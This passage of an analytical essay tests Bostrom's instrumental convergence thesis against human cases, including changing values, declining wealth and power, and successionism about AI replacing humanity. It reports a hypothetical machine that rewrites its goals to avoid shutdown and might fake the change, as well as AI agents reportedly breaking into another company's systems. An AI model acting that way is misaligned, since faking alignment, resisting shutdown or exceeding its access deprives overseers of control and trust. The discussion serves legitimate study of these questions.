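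The student is fairly easy to reconcile with goal-content integrity. She already values music a little, or at least values becoming someone who does, and the course serves that goal. The prospective parent is harder to reconcile, because people thinking about having children often treat other parents' contentment as a reason to go ahead, whereas Gandhi would not be reassured if everyone who had taken the pill said they enjoyed killing. Prospective parents seem to give some weight to what they will value later, as well as to what they value now.

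### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose, and he describes four factors that could lead it to do so. The first is social signalling. If others can see what an agent wants, it may do better by wanting something that makes them trust it. Second, other people may have preferences about the agent's goals, and it could change its goals to please or spite them. A man might try to become fond of children because his wife hopes he will. Third, an agent can have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone moved by compassion. Fourth, storing part of a goal may take more resources than it is worth if that part will almost never make a difference. This is mainly a problem for machines, though a person might let an old ambition to walk on the moon lapse for much the same reason.

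Miller and colleagues develop the idea of signalling in the most detail. In their story, a machine that cares only about paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function, the formal statement of what it wants, to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It also makes its code easier to understand so that people can check that the change is real. The machine expects to make more paperclips this way than if it had kept its old goal.

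Miller and his co-authors think that most changes of this kind probably happen under three conditions. The agent must expect that changing its utility function will serve the old one better than keeping it, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. A machine much more powerful than everyone else doesn't need their trust, so it would keep its goals. Even a weaker machine would do better to fake the change if it could get away with it, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

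A series of such changes can go badly wrong. Miller and his co-authors imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and seal it by each giving equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because peace will bring enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change is an improvement by the machine's values at the time, but the original paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by making the first change only on condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original values. The Russian nobleman's document has a similar purpose. A young politician who gives up one conviction at each election has no such safeguard, and may end his career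 working against the cause that brought him into politics.

Miller and his co-authors present these cases as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, because how the machine changes its goals depends on how intelligent it is. The cases also show that an agent can have an instrumental reason to give up part of a final goal, which is the point that matters for the human cases. The usefulness claim allows for such exceptions. People can partly read each other's motives, so this situation may be fairly common among them. But it doesn't explain the prospective parent, since hardly anyone has a baby in order to seem more trustworthy.

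Bostrom offers other explanations for her choice. She may have a final goal of becoming the kind of person who cares about someone else for that person's own sake. Or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and accept the change in her goals as part of that. He also notes that people's goals can be inconsistent, so they might want to change some of them to reduce the conflict.

He adds that people often seem happy to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. We want our beliefs about our goals to change as we learn more about ourselves. A man who thought he cared only about his work may realise when his daughter is born that he had always wanted a family. He has corrected a mistake about his goals, but the goals themselves may not have changed.

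These explanations account for many parents, but not for a man who agrees to have a child for his wife's sake. He has no wish to become a loving father, but he fully expects to become one and doesn't mind. The explanations also account better for the violinist's welcoming a new goal than for her calm about losing her old one. She has no reason to protect the old goal if she wants to record the sonatas only while she cares about them, but if she wants the recording to exist whatever she comes to feel, she should book the studio before the baby arrives.

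### How willing people are to change

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their own traits. In one online study, according to Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, 357 American university students rated 19 traits. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports that people ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental to personal identity, and empathy and kindness as the most. People were much more reluctant to enhance the traits they considered fundamental, and the concern they mentioned most often was authenticity.

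The convergent goals can explain why people would accept a better memory, which helps with almost anything, but not why they would refuse a drug that made them kinder. Someone who values kindness doesn't need to refuse more of it to protect that value, just as Gandhi doesn't need to refuse a pill that would make him more peaceful.

Riis and colleagues also found that participants were more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. With that slogan, the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. The slogan doesn't change what a drug would do to anyone's goals, so the participants seem to have cared more about whether they would still be themselves than about what their later selves would try to achieve.

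When no drug is involved, most people want to change their personalities. In a survey by Hudson and Roberts (2014), reported in W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, between 87 and 97 percent of people wanted to change at least somewhat on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include neuroticism and agreeableness. *Who in the world is trying to change their personality traits* (Baranski and colleagues, 2021) found that 60.4 percent of 13,278 college students around the world said they were currently trying to change their personalities, ranging from 21.4 percent in Kenya to 81.9 percent in Thailand. Among those who described their aim, 29.7 percent wanted more emotional stability and 19.7 percent wanted to be more conscientious, but only 13.5 percent wanted to be more agreeable.

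Most of these changes would leave people's final goals unchanged. An anxious student who wants to be calmer, or a disorganised one who wants to finish her essays on time, is trying to get better at pursuing what she already cares about. That is closer to Bostrom's convergent goal of cognitive enhancement than to a change of values.

*Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) comes closer to values because it covers 24 "character strengths", including kindness and spirituality. Gander and Wagner surveyed 2,792 German-speaking adults who had signed up for an online well-being programme, and then 6,787 English speakers from a broader sample. On average, both groups wanted more of all 24 strengths. A strength's moral value didn't predict how much people wanted to change it, but its connection with well-being did. So people seem open to changing their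 moral traits, at least when they can do it without a drug. They mostly wanted more of the strengths they lacked, except for spirituality. Among the German speakers, the more spiritual participants tended to want more of it.

These studies all asked about changes that people would probably regard as improvements, and none offered anything like Gandhi's pill. A better test would offer religious people a safe treatment that would remove their faith but leave them just as happy, or offer campaigners one that would stop them caring about their cause. If most of them refused, as seems likely, that would show that their present values limit their openness to change.

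### Counterexample, higher-order goal or uncertainty?

A higher-order final goal explains the music student's change well, and there is evidence for it besides the change itself. She chose the course, she is pleased when she begins to hear more in a symphony, and she would refuse a pill that made her love lift music instead. Uncertainty about one's goals explains other cases, but it is harder to confirm. A new father who says he always wanted a family may be right, or he may be describing his past in terms of his new values, so his behaviour before the child arrived is better evidence than his later account.

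Much of the remaining value change involves desires that people want satisfied only while they have them. People let their taste in music or their career plans change because they never wanted to hold their later selves to them. Bostrom's argument gives nobody a reason to preserve a goal that matters only while they have it, so these cases aren't counterexamples, even though they involve neither a higher-order goal nor uncertainty.

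The best candidate for a counterexample is someone who wants an outcome even if she later stops caring about it, expects to stop caring, could easily guard against that, and doesn't bother. A law student, for example, might want to defend poor tenants but take a job at a firm where she has seen every idealist before her lose interest in such work. If she doubts that she will lose interest too, she is mistaken. If she means to set up a monthly donation that would outlast her ideals but never gets round to it, her instrumental rationality has failed. But if she is content to let her older self decide what to do with the money, then either she cares less about the tenants than she thought, or she gives her future values an authority that an agent judging by its present goals would never give them.

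Many people seem similarly unconcerned about losing at least some of their values. This doesn't weaken the usefulness claim, since the tenants would be better off if the student kept her ideals or set up the donation. But it is a problem for the prediction. People wear seat belts and see doctors to protect their lives, and very few do as much to protect their values. Anyone who expected people to guard their goals as carefully as the nobleman did would usually be wrong.

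## People who do not seek wealth or power

Many people turn down promotions, never consider running for office, or lose interest in getting richer once they are comfortable. Yet most people are careful with money, even if they are careless about their values. They spend much of their waking lives earning it and lock up what they buy. Power over others isn't on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, but it works much like the resources that are, because it lets a person use what other people have and can do.

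### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador popularised the objection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability doesn't supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance and therefore have more offspring, so we tend to assume that intelligence and the wish to dominate go together. LeCun and Zador see no reason why AI systems, which have no such history, would want to take over the world.

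LeCun and Zador also cite Asian elephants. The females are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. LeCun and Zador think dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that among humans "those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us".

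The psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which he adapted in the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He attributes human goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources to the competition in natural selection. He argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

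LeCun has repeated the argument since. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said there was "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over". According to CoinGeek, he told the *Financial Times* that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. An essay on the website Human Progress uses the argument explicitly against instrumental convergence. It quotes Pinker's joke that one advanced form of intelligence did evolve without the urge to conquer: "They're called women." But a note to the essay concedes that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. Self-preservation and protecting one's goals from change are two of Bostrom's five convergent goals.

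Bostrom would agree with much of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But his argument that agents will tend to acquire resources doesn't assume a wish to dominate, because resources help with whatever else an agent wants. Pinker himself describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and money is a means to many goals. The argument from natural selection therefore counts against the idea that intelligent agents will want power for its own sake, which neither Omohundro nor Bostrom claims.

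LeCun's latest comments leave the same gap. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents such as one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He blamed poor oversight and badly designed containment, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That may be true, but it doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which is about agents that cause harm while pursuing the goals people gave them.

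Pinker has a better reply to the idea of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a brilliant system wouldn't sacrifice everything to one of them. This describes people such as Thorstad, who cares about more than money and so wouldn't rob a bank. But the argument assumes that the agent has conflicting goals. If Thorstad cared only about money, the ability to balance goals would give him no reason not to rob the bank.

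The evidence about clever people is more relevant to the prediction, but LeCun and Zador cite no study of whether clever people seek power less than others do. Einstein is a mixed example. In 1952 Israel offered him its presidency, a largely ceremonial post, and he declined, partly because he thought he had no aptitude for dealing with people. But in 1939 influence had been useful to him for something he cared about. He signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and his fame helped the letter get a hearing.

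### How much money people say they want

The social psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries how much money they wanted. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). They then chose one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes rising in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

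Bain and Bongiorno made the chance of winning the same in every lottery because people might otherwise have asked for less money to avoid the long hours, risky investments or crimes they associated with getting it. A participant who chose $10 million turned down $100 billion that would have taken no more effort.

In every country, only a minority chose the top prize. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that the share ranged from 8 percent in China to 39 percent in Indonesia. In the United States it was 32 percent. According to Cosmos, in 86 percent of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and Bain reports that in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Few people in any country chose the smallest prizes. Choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell to very few at $1 billion, and rose again at $100 billion.

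Ten million dollars is modest compared with a hundred billion, but it is far more than most of the participants are ever likely to own, so nearly all of them were saying that they would like to be much richer. Their answers support the prediction that people with very different aims want resources, but count against the stronger claim that they want as much as they can get.

But people's answers to a hypothetical offer may not match what they would want if the offer were real. A man who thinks $10 million would satisfy him might change his mind after moving to a street where everyone has $20 million. The national figures are also rough, since Quartz reports a sample of about 220 people per country. Even with perfectly random sampling, a true share of 30 percent could come out as 24 or 36 percent.

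A more serious limit for this purpose is that the question was about the participant's own ideal life, and one person can only eat, drive or live in so much. Someone who wanted to rid the world of malaria could use billions, but a question about her ideal life might not bring malaria to mind. People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, which gives this suspicion some support. But most of them still planned to spend it on themselves, and their value rankings showed no more concern for helping others than those of other participants.

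Economists objected that earlier work had already shown people's wants to be insatiable. Richard Easterlin and his colleagues used an American survey that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they still wanted about two more of these goods than they had. Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analysed the full data, covering 11,865 people over 16 years. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

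Reviewers of this second study pointed out that people who own all ten goods may still want other things. Bain replies in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin had relied on the same list. He adds that only about half of those surveyed said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. This is better evidence, because money can buy things that aren't on any list. But a teacher who doesn't want "a lot of money" would probably still accept a five percent rise.

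### Costs, rivals and the eleventh hive

Bostrom accepts that people usually gather far more than they need to stay alive, and he thinks they often do it for social reasons, such as gaining status, friends or a mate. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a superintelligent machine without such reasons would be content with a modest supply. He argues that the value of resources depends on what their owner can make from them, and that whether they are worth acquiring also depends on what it takes to get them.

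Most people could do little with a mountain of iron ore. A machine with much better technology could turn the ore into computers or defences. If it could build a space probe that made copies of itself, it could collect matter from a large part of the universe by launching just one. A machine without serious rivals also wouldn't have to fight for what it took. Bostrom contrasts this with agents that lack such technology, or that compete with others as powerful as themselves. They may often find that acquiring more isn't worthwhile, and people are in that position.

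Suppose a woman keeps bees, and her *n*th hive is worth 120/*n* to her, so the first is worth 120, the second 60 and the third 40. The value falls because her family eats the first jars of honey and she gives the later ones to people she hardly knows. If a hive must be worth at least 12 to justify the work, she should stop at ten, since the tenth is worth exactly 12 and the eleventh only about 10.9.

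Better equipment could change this without changing what she wants. If it cut the cost of a hive to 3, she would stop at 40 hives, because 120/40 = 3. At a cost of 0.01, she would keep 12,000. If hives were free, she would never stop, because every extra hive is worth something to her. Whether she looks contented or insatiable can therefore depend on the cost of a hive.

She has a reason to get the eleventh hive even when hives cost 12, but the reason is too weak for her to act on. Most people are in the same position with many ways of earning money. A lawyer on a good salary could earn a little more by delivering pizzas at night. The money would be useful to him, but less useful than sleep. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he writes that agents would care about their own survival "to some degree". The usefulness claim requires only that more resources would help, but the prediction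 also requires that they help enough to justify what the agent gives up to get them.

People who turn down high-powered careers may value money and power as the thesis suggests, but decline because a promotion would take up their evenings and weekends and often lose them friends. But this explanation doesn't work for the lottery, where winning a larger prize requires no such sacrifice.

A second beekeeper might also value his first hive at 120, but value each further hive at 12 less than the one before, so that the tenth is worth 12 and the eleventh nothing. When hives cost 12, he and the woman both stop at ten. When hives are free, he still stops at ten, while she keeps adding more forever. Bostrom's argument about falling costs applies to her but not to him, though nobody could tell them apart by watching them at the old price. Most of the lottery participants look more like the man.

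### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argues in a footnote that agents like the second beekeeper may be rarer than they seem. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Like the system that Goldstein and Robinson describe, it could keep using resources to check its work.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agent has made a mistake, and each check has a 90% chance of correcting any mistake that remains. The first check reduces the chance of a mistake to 1 in 1,000, which adds 0.009 to the probability that the agent has achieved its goal. The second check adds 0.0009 and the third adds 0.00009. If each check has a downside that the agent considers as bad as losing 0.0005 of that probability, it should make two checks and stop. If checks have no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it should keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more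 checks.

People rarely behave like this, even when a goal matters to them. A man who has locked his front door may go back once to try the handle, but then he goes to bed, because he wants to sleep more than he wants the slight extra certainty of checking all night. Bostrom's agent keeps checking only as long as no other action has a higher expected value, and people almost always have something else to do.

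The example also requires an agent that wants to maximize its probability of success. An agent that wanted to be 99.95 percent sure of its 32 paperclips would stop after the second check, however little effort the third one took. Many human goals seem to be like this. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement usually wants to be fairly sure of it, and doesn't keep saving forever to remove all doubt. Bostrom's footnote shows that a limited goal can lead to unlimited acquisition, but it doesn't show that most limited goals would.

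### People who gave up what they already had

Some people who could easily have gained more power or wealth gave up what they had, which we would not expect if difficulty is what usually stops people from seeking more.

The Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305 and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast. Three years later his former colleagues asked him to return. According to a later Roman history, he replied that if they could see the vegetables he had planted with his own hands, they would never suggest it.

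He could easily have returned to power, but keeping it might have been dangerous and demanding. Most of the emperors in the fifty years before his reign had died violently, and those who survived had armies to pay and frontiers to defend. A man who mainly wanted to garden in peace had good reason to think that ruling would interfere. A $100 billion lottery prize could also be a burden, since its winner might never again be able to walk down the street without a bodyguard. Bain and Bongiorno removed the effort of getting the money, but participants may still have considered the trouble that comes with being so rich.

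The Christian writer Lactantius reports that after Diocletian retired, the emperor Maximinus Daia sent Diocletian's daughter into exile and refused his repeated requests for her return. Diocletian would have had a much better chance of getting her back if he had still been emperor. Power was still useful for something he cared about, even though he may have been right to think that the garden was worth more to him than the throne.

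George Washington gave up command of the American army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms, though he could probably have had a third. He was still interested in other resources. In 1784 he crossed the mountains to inspect his western lands and deal with the people who had settled on them without his permission. He also cared whether the new republic would last, and a president who held on to office might have damaged it. According to Bostrom, a ruler who isn't certain of staying in control may similarly avoid creating powers that would be dangerous in someone else's hands.

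Giving up a fortune seems harder to explain by the burden of keeping it, because a rich heir can pay others to manage it. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave his inheritance to his siblings in 1919 and became a village schoolteacher. He wanted to live simply, and his plain rooms and clothes are evidence of this independent of the gift. A fortune would have made this unusual final goal harder to achieve. Yet ten years later, after returning to philosophy at Cambridge, he needed a grant from Trinity College to continue his work.

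The Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn had a different reason for giving up wealth. She thought nobody should have so much power by accident of birth, and she had campaigned for taxes on wealth. In 2024 she let a council of fifty residents of Austria decide how to give away 25 million euros of her inheritance. If she gave the money up partly to draw attention to her cause, she was spending a resource on something she wanted. If she would have given it up even in secret, because she thought it wrong to keep it, she was acting on a principle and not on what the money could achieve.

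These people are famous partly because what they did is rare. But we can't infer much about everyone else from how rare it is among rulers, since people who don't want power seldom become rulers. Heirs are a fairer test because they get their money without seeking it, and most of them appear to keep it.

The lottery participants are more numerous and more ordinary, so they are a bigger problem for the prediction. Many of them presumably care about sick children or a struggling relative, and $100 billion would help with that even if they spent none of it on themselves. Some may not have thought of giving the money away. Others may have felt that nobody should be that rich, or that so much money would ruin their lives. Bain and Bongiorno could distinguish these people from those who have no use for more money by offering the lotteries again, with everything above $10 million going to causes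 of the winner's choice. If most participants switched to the top prize, they had a use for the money but didn't want to own it. If they still chose $10 million, resources beyond that point would probably be useless to them, even though the first few million would have helped them a great deal.

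## People who welcome replacement by AI

Some people think humanity should one day voluntarily step aside and leave the future to AI systems. This view is usually called successionism.

Successionists seem to reject several convergent goals. They would let humanity die out or lose control, give its resources to something else, and accept successors who may want different things. But their reasons vary widely, and some fit the thesis quite well.

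### Who has welcomed it

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for replacement by machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for us at first and then to seek their own fortunes, while humanity faded away like an aged parent. He thought little had to be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes Moravec as saying he is less alarmed than many because he sees future machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

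Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, is probably the best-known successionist among today's AI researchers. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI systems, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He gave four reasons: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He admits that some versions of succession would be bad, but encourages people to think about it positively. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he says that we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

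Sutton is an awkward witness against instrumental convergence, because his fourth step comes close to asserting it. If the most intelligent agents are bound to end up with resources and power, one likely reason is that such things are useful to them. (Another is that people will hand power over to systems that do good work.)

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once we can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should replace our species with them. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity could die out gradually as each generation had fewer children than the last, or one generation could have only artificial children.

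Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, wants people to design what he calls a "worthy successor". According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, this is an entity more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and therefore of greater moral value. His podcast series on the subject includes an interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, which Faggella titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

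Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is often listed as a successionist, but his view is known mainly from other people's accounts. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark says that Page, arguing with Elon Musk at a party, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for siding with humans. Page might have put his view more carefully in writing.

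Other AI researchers find these views appalling. Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on deep learning, responded to Page and Sutton in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He said they were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that it should be a crime to deliberately give interests of their own to AI systems that might be able to defeat us.

It is hard to say how many people agree with Sutton or Shiller. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) summarises a Wired report on a symposium that Faggella held for about a hundred guests in a San Francisco mansion, but people also go to symposiums to socialise, so attendance doesn't show agreement. Kulveit, who worries about the spread of successionism, thinks that people who build AI more often justify their work in other ways, for example by saying that it is better if the good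 guys get there first. There is little survey evidence, and a useful survey would have to ask under what conditions replacement is acceptable, because someone might accept it only if the successors were conscious and humanity had agreed to it.

### When the successors carry on the same goals

Suppose a mathematician wants most of all for somebody to prove a certain conjecture, and she doesn't mind who does it. A gifted student who took up the problem after her death would be as good to her as living another forty years, or better if the student were cleverer than she is. She would have the same reason to be pleased if a machine took it up.

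Bostrom takes a similar view of software that can copy itself, swap memories and download skills. Such programs would not divide neatly into separate persons, so he suggests that it might be better to tell them apart by their final values, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies, memories or abilities. A thread continues as long as something pursues the same final values. An agent that cares only about those values loses nothing when it stops running if an equally capable successor shares them.

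Moravec made a similar claim about people in *Mind Children*, arguing that a person is the pattern of what goes on in her head and body rather than the material it goes on in. He was writing about people copying their minds into computers, but anyone who thinks this way will find it easier to see a machine as a descendant. People without such a theory also rely on successors. For example, the founder of a village school can retire happily once she has found a head teacher who believes in the school as she does.

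Yet the founder doesn't feel that this has made her immortal. Most people have some goals that anyone could achieve and others that only they can achieve. The founder wants the school to flourish, and she also wants to walk in the Pyrenees with her sister. Continuity of goals can substitute for her survival where the school is concerned, because the new head teacher can help it flourish, but the founder has to be alive to walk with her sister.

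In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. The phrase recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asked readers to imagine living out their normal lives knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. Scheffler thought that many activities would then seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer. Artificial offspring could restore the point of some of them. A composer might be content with an audience of machines that loved her music, although a cancer researcher would benefit less because machines don't get cancer.

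Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, accept a successor only in an emergency. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe us out, they think it might be useful to envision a successor that could hand down what was valuable about us. The unusual situation explains why they accept a successor. If somebody found a cure for the virus, Lavazza and Vilaça would presumably go back to preserving humans.

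People who accept replacement by AI because it would share their final goals are still pursuing those goals. They should therefore refuse a successor that doesn't share them, and such a refusal would be evidence of the goals separate from the acceptance. For example, a mathematician who would leave the world to machines that love proofs has no reason to leave it to machines that don't care about mathematics.

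### When it doesn't matter whose lives they are

Shiller's argument applies even if the successors don't resemble us or want what we want. He starts from the principle, which most people accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves a little better off by doing far greater harm to future generations. This holds even when our choice affects which people will be born. If we burn coal and a different set of people grow up in a hotter world as a result, they can't complain that we made them worse off, since they would otherwise not exist, but burning it still seems wrong.

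Shiller then argues that we have a similar reason to benefit future generations when we can do so with little sacrifice. He can't find a good way to separate the two principles. When our choice determines who will exist, it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. A rule against lowering welfare can then only mean that we shouldn't choose the future with less welfare, which seems to imply that we should choose the one with more.

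He also assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our vices. Unlike people, artificial creatures need not age, get cancer, want things they can't have, or be cruel to one another. They might also need much less land and energy, so the same planet could support more of them.

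Suppose the resources for one human life, worth 50 units of welfare, could instead support four artificial lives worth 90 each. Someone who wants the most total welfare, no matter whose it is, would choose the artificial lives, because 360 is more than 50. She would choose them even if she were far from certain that they would be conscious. If they are worth nothing without consciousness, and the chance that they are conscious is *c*, their expected value is 360*c*, which is more than 50 whenever *c* is above about 0.14. Many people would hesitate to replace humanity on a one-in-seven chance that its successors would be conscious, which suggests that they want more from the future than the largest expected total of welfare.

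Shiller considers several replies. One is that we could improve human beings instead, but he thinks it will be easier to start afresh than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair. Another is that a world with humans in it is more diverse. He answers that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than we do, and that we could still keep a few small communities of humans for diversity. He allows that a sceptic may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

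A person who accepts the argument has an impartial final goal, and stepping aside serves it. She resembles the parent at the flooded cellar, except that the lives she wants to make room for don't exist yet. Her goal is perhaps less unusual than it looks, since many people care somewhat about the welfare of strangers, but she is unusual in letting it outweigh everything else.

We can check whether someone who welcomes replacement really cares only about welfare. If she does, she should also give money to people she will never meet and worry about animals. Shiller does extend the argument to animals, suggesting in a footnote that replacing all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures would be about as plausible as replacing humans, because there is so much suffering in nature. She should also change her mind if the successors turned out to feel nothing, as the title of Rees's interview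 implies he would. If she would be just as glad to leave the world to unconscious machines, she must have some other reason for welcoming replacement.

### Accepting whatever progress brings

A third group seems to have no particular hopes about what the successors will be like. They regard succession as the next stage of evolution or progress, and think we should accept it for that reason.

Sutton told Patel that we should step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". From there he sees four great stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. He argues that people, animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers will understand artificial minds and be able to change them. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025)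 reports that he told an audience in Shanghai much the same, and presented AI as the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe.

If succession is inevitable, it makes sense not to waste effort fighting it. A man who learns that the council will replace his street with a park whatever he does may as well look forward to the park. His goals haven't changed, and he might well start a petition if he thought it would save his house. People who accept succession for this reason are acting on a belief about what is possible, and critics such as Bengio think that belief is false.

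Inevitability is a poor reason to welcome replacement, however, since death is inevitable too. Effective accelerationists appeal to physics instead. According to a statement of the movement's principles quoted by Kulveit, the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, and the movement aims to help this process along. But speeding up a process is a goal, and money, computers and political influence are all useful for it, so accelerationists are unlikely to have given up the convergent goals.

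An agent that was equally satisfied with every outcome would have no instrumental reason to survive or to own anything, because nothing could help it get what it wanted. It would be another exception to the universal version of the thesis. But Sutton prefers some outcomes to others. He told Patel that we should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". He also said that he is open to change partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad".

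Some of Sutton's other reasons are ethical. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Speaking to Patel, he warned against the feeling that things should always go our way because we were here first, and he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future turn out as one wants. Someone who gives up control for these reasons may be like the customer who hands back the extra change. She could grant that keeping control of the machines would get her more of what she wants and still think it wrong. If so, she isn't choosing by outcomes, and the reasoning behind instrumental convergence doesn't apply to her.

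### Would the successors care?

Some people would step aside for AI successors because they expect those successors to share their values or live wonderful lives. Nate Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that this expectation is wrong.

He would count it as a good outcome if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own kind of fun, even in ways he could barely understand. But he expects the AI systems we are on course to build to make the future bleak, with no fun or wonder. He grants that people have generous desires as well as selfish ones. They want other people to enjoy their ice cream, and even want alien creatures to get the alien things they want. But these generous desires are still human desires, and other minds need not share them. Our fondness for an ant queen doesn't make her fond of us. If we want AI systems to care about other minds, we have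 to find out how to make them care.

Soares thinks people arguing about succession often miss this point. When he says that AI systems should have good values, his opponents take him to mean that everyone should share the same tastes, such as preferring vanilla to chocolate. He understands them to be saying that machines will come to care about others without anyone arranging it.

If he is right, many successionists are mistaken about the facts, like the woman who stopped paying into her pension because she thought the world was about to end. In that case, we couldn't tell from their acceptance of AI whether they want their values to last.

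Successionists have several conflicting answers. One is that the successors are likely to have good values anyway. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that humans became generous because they evolved among others whose help they needed, so AI systems that had to cooperate during training might become generous too. According to another commenter, the economist Robin Hanson seems to think that any descendants able to spread to the stars will be doing complex and valuable things.

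In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano sets out a different answer on behalf of Hanson and Sutton. On this view, humans and AI systems probably want different things, and from our point of view it would be better if we got our way. But we shouldn't go to any lengths to get it, or keep machines in servitude forever, because we wouldn't want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. We have also gained from earlier changes in values that our ancestors would sometimes have preferred to prevent. A dead future full of paperclips is also an unrealistic picture of what AI systems would make. Christiano himself doesn't draw Sutton's conclusion. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, and thought we should try hard to avoid a takeover.

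This second answer is that we owe the machines some freedom even if they use it badly, so most of it would hold even if Soares were right that good values don't arise automatically. Sutton leans toward this view. When Patel compared AI systems to children, whom we try to raise with good values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on, and added that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

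Shiller disagrees less with Soares. He assumes that we can choose what the successors will be like, and Soares says he would be thrilled if we could make AI systems that care about sentient beings everywhere. They disagree about how hard this will be, and Shiller offers little evidence that it will be easy. Faggella also requires a successor to be worthy, which implies that some would not be. In a January 2026 interview with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), he discussed which kinds of succession to avoid. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an online critique of successionism, agrees that many versions of it are obviously bad but thinks it is too early to rule out all of them.

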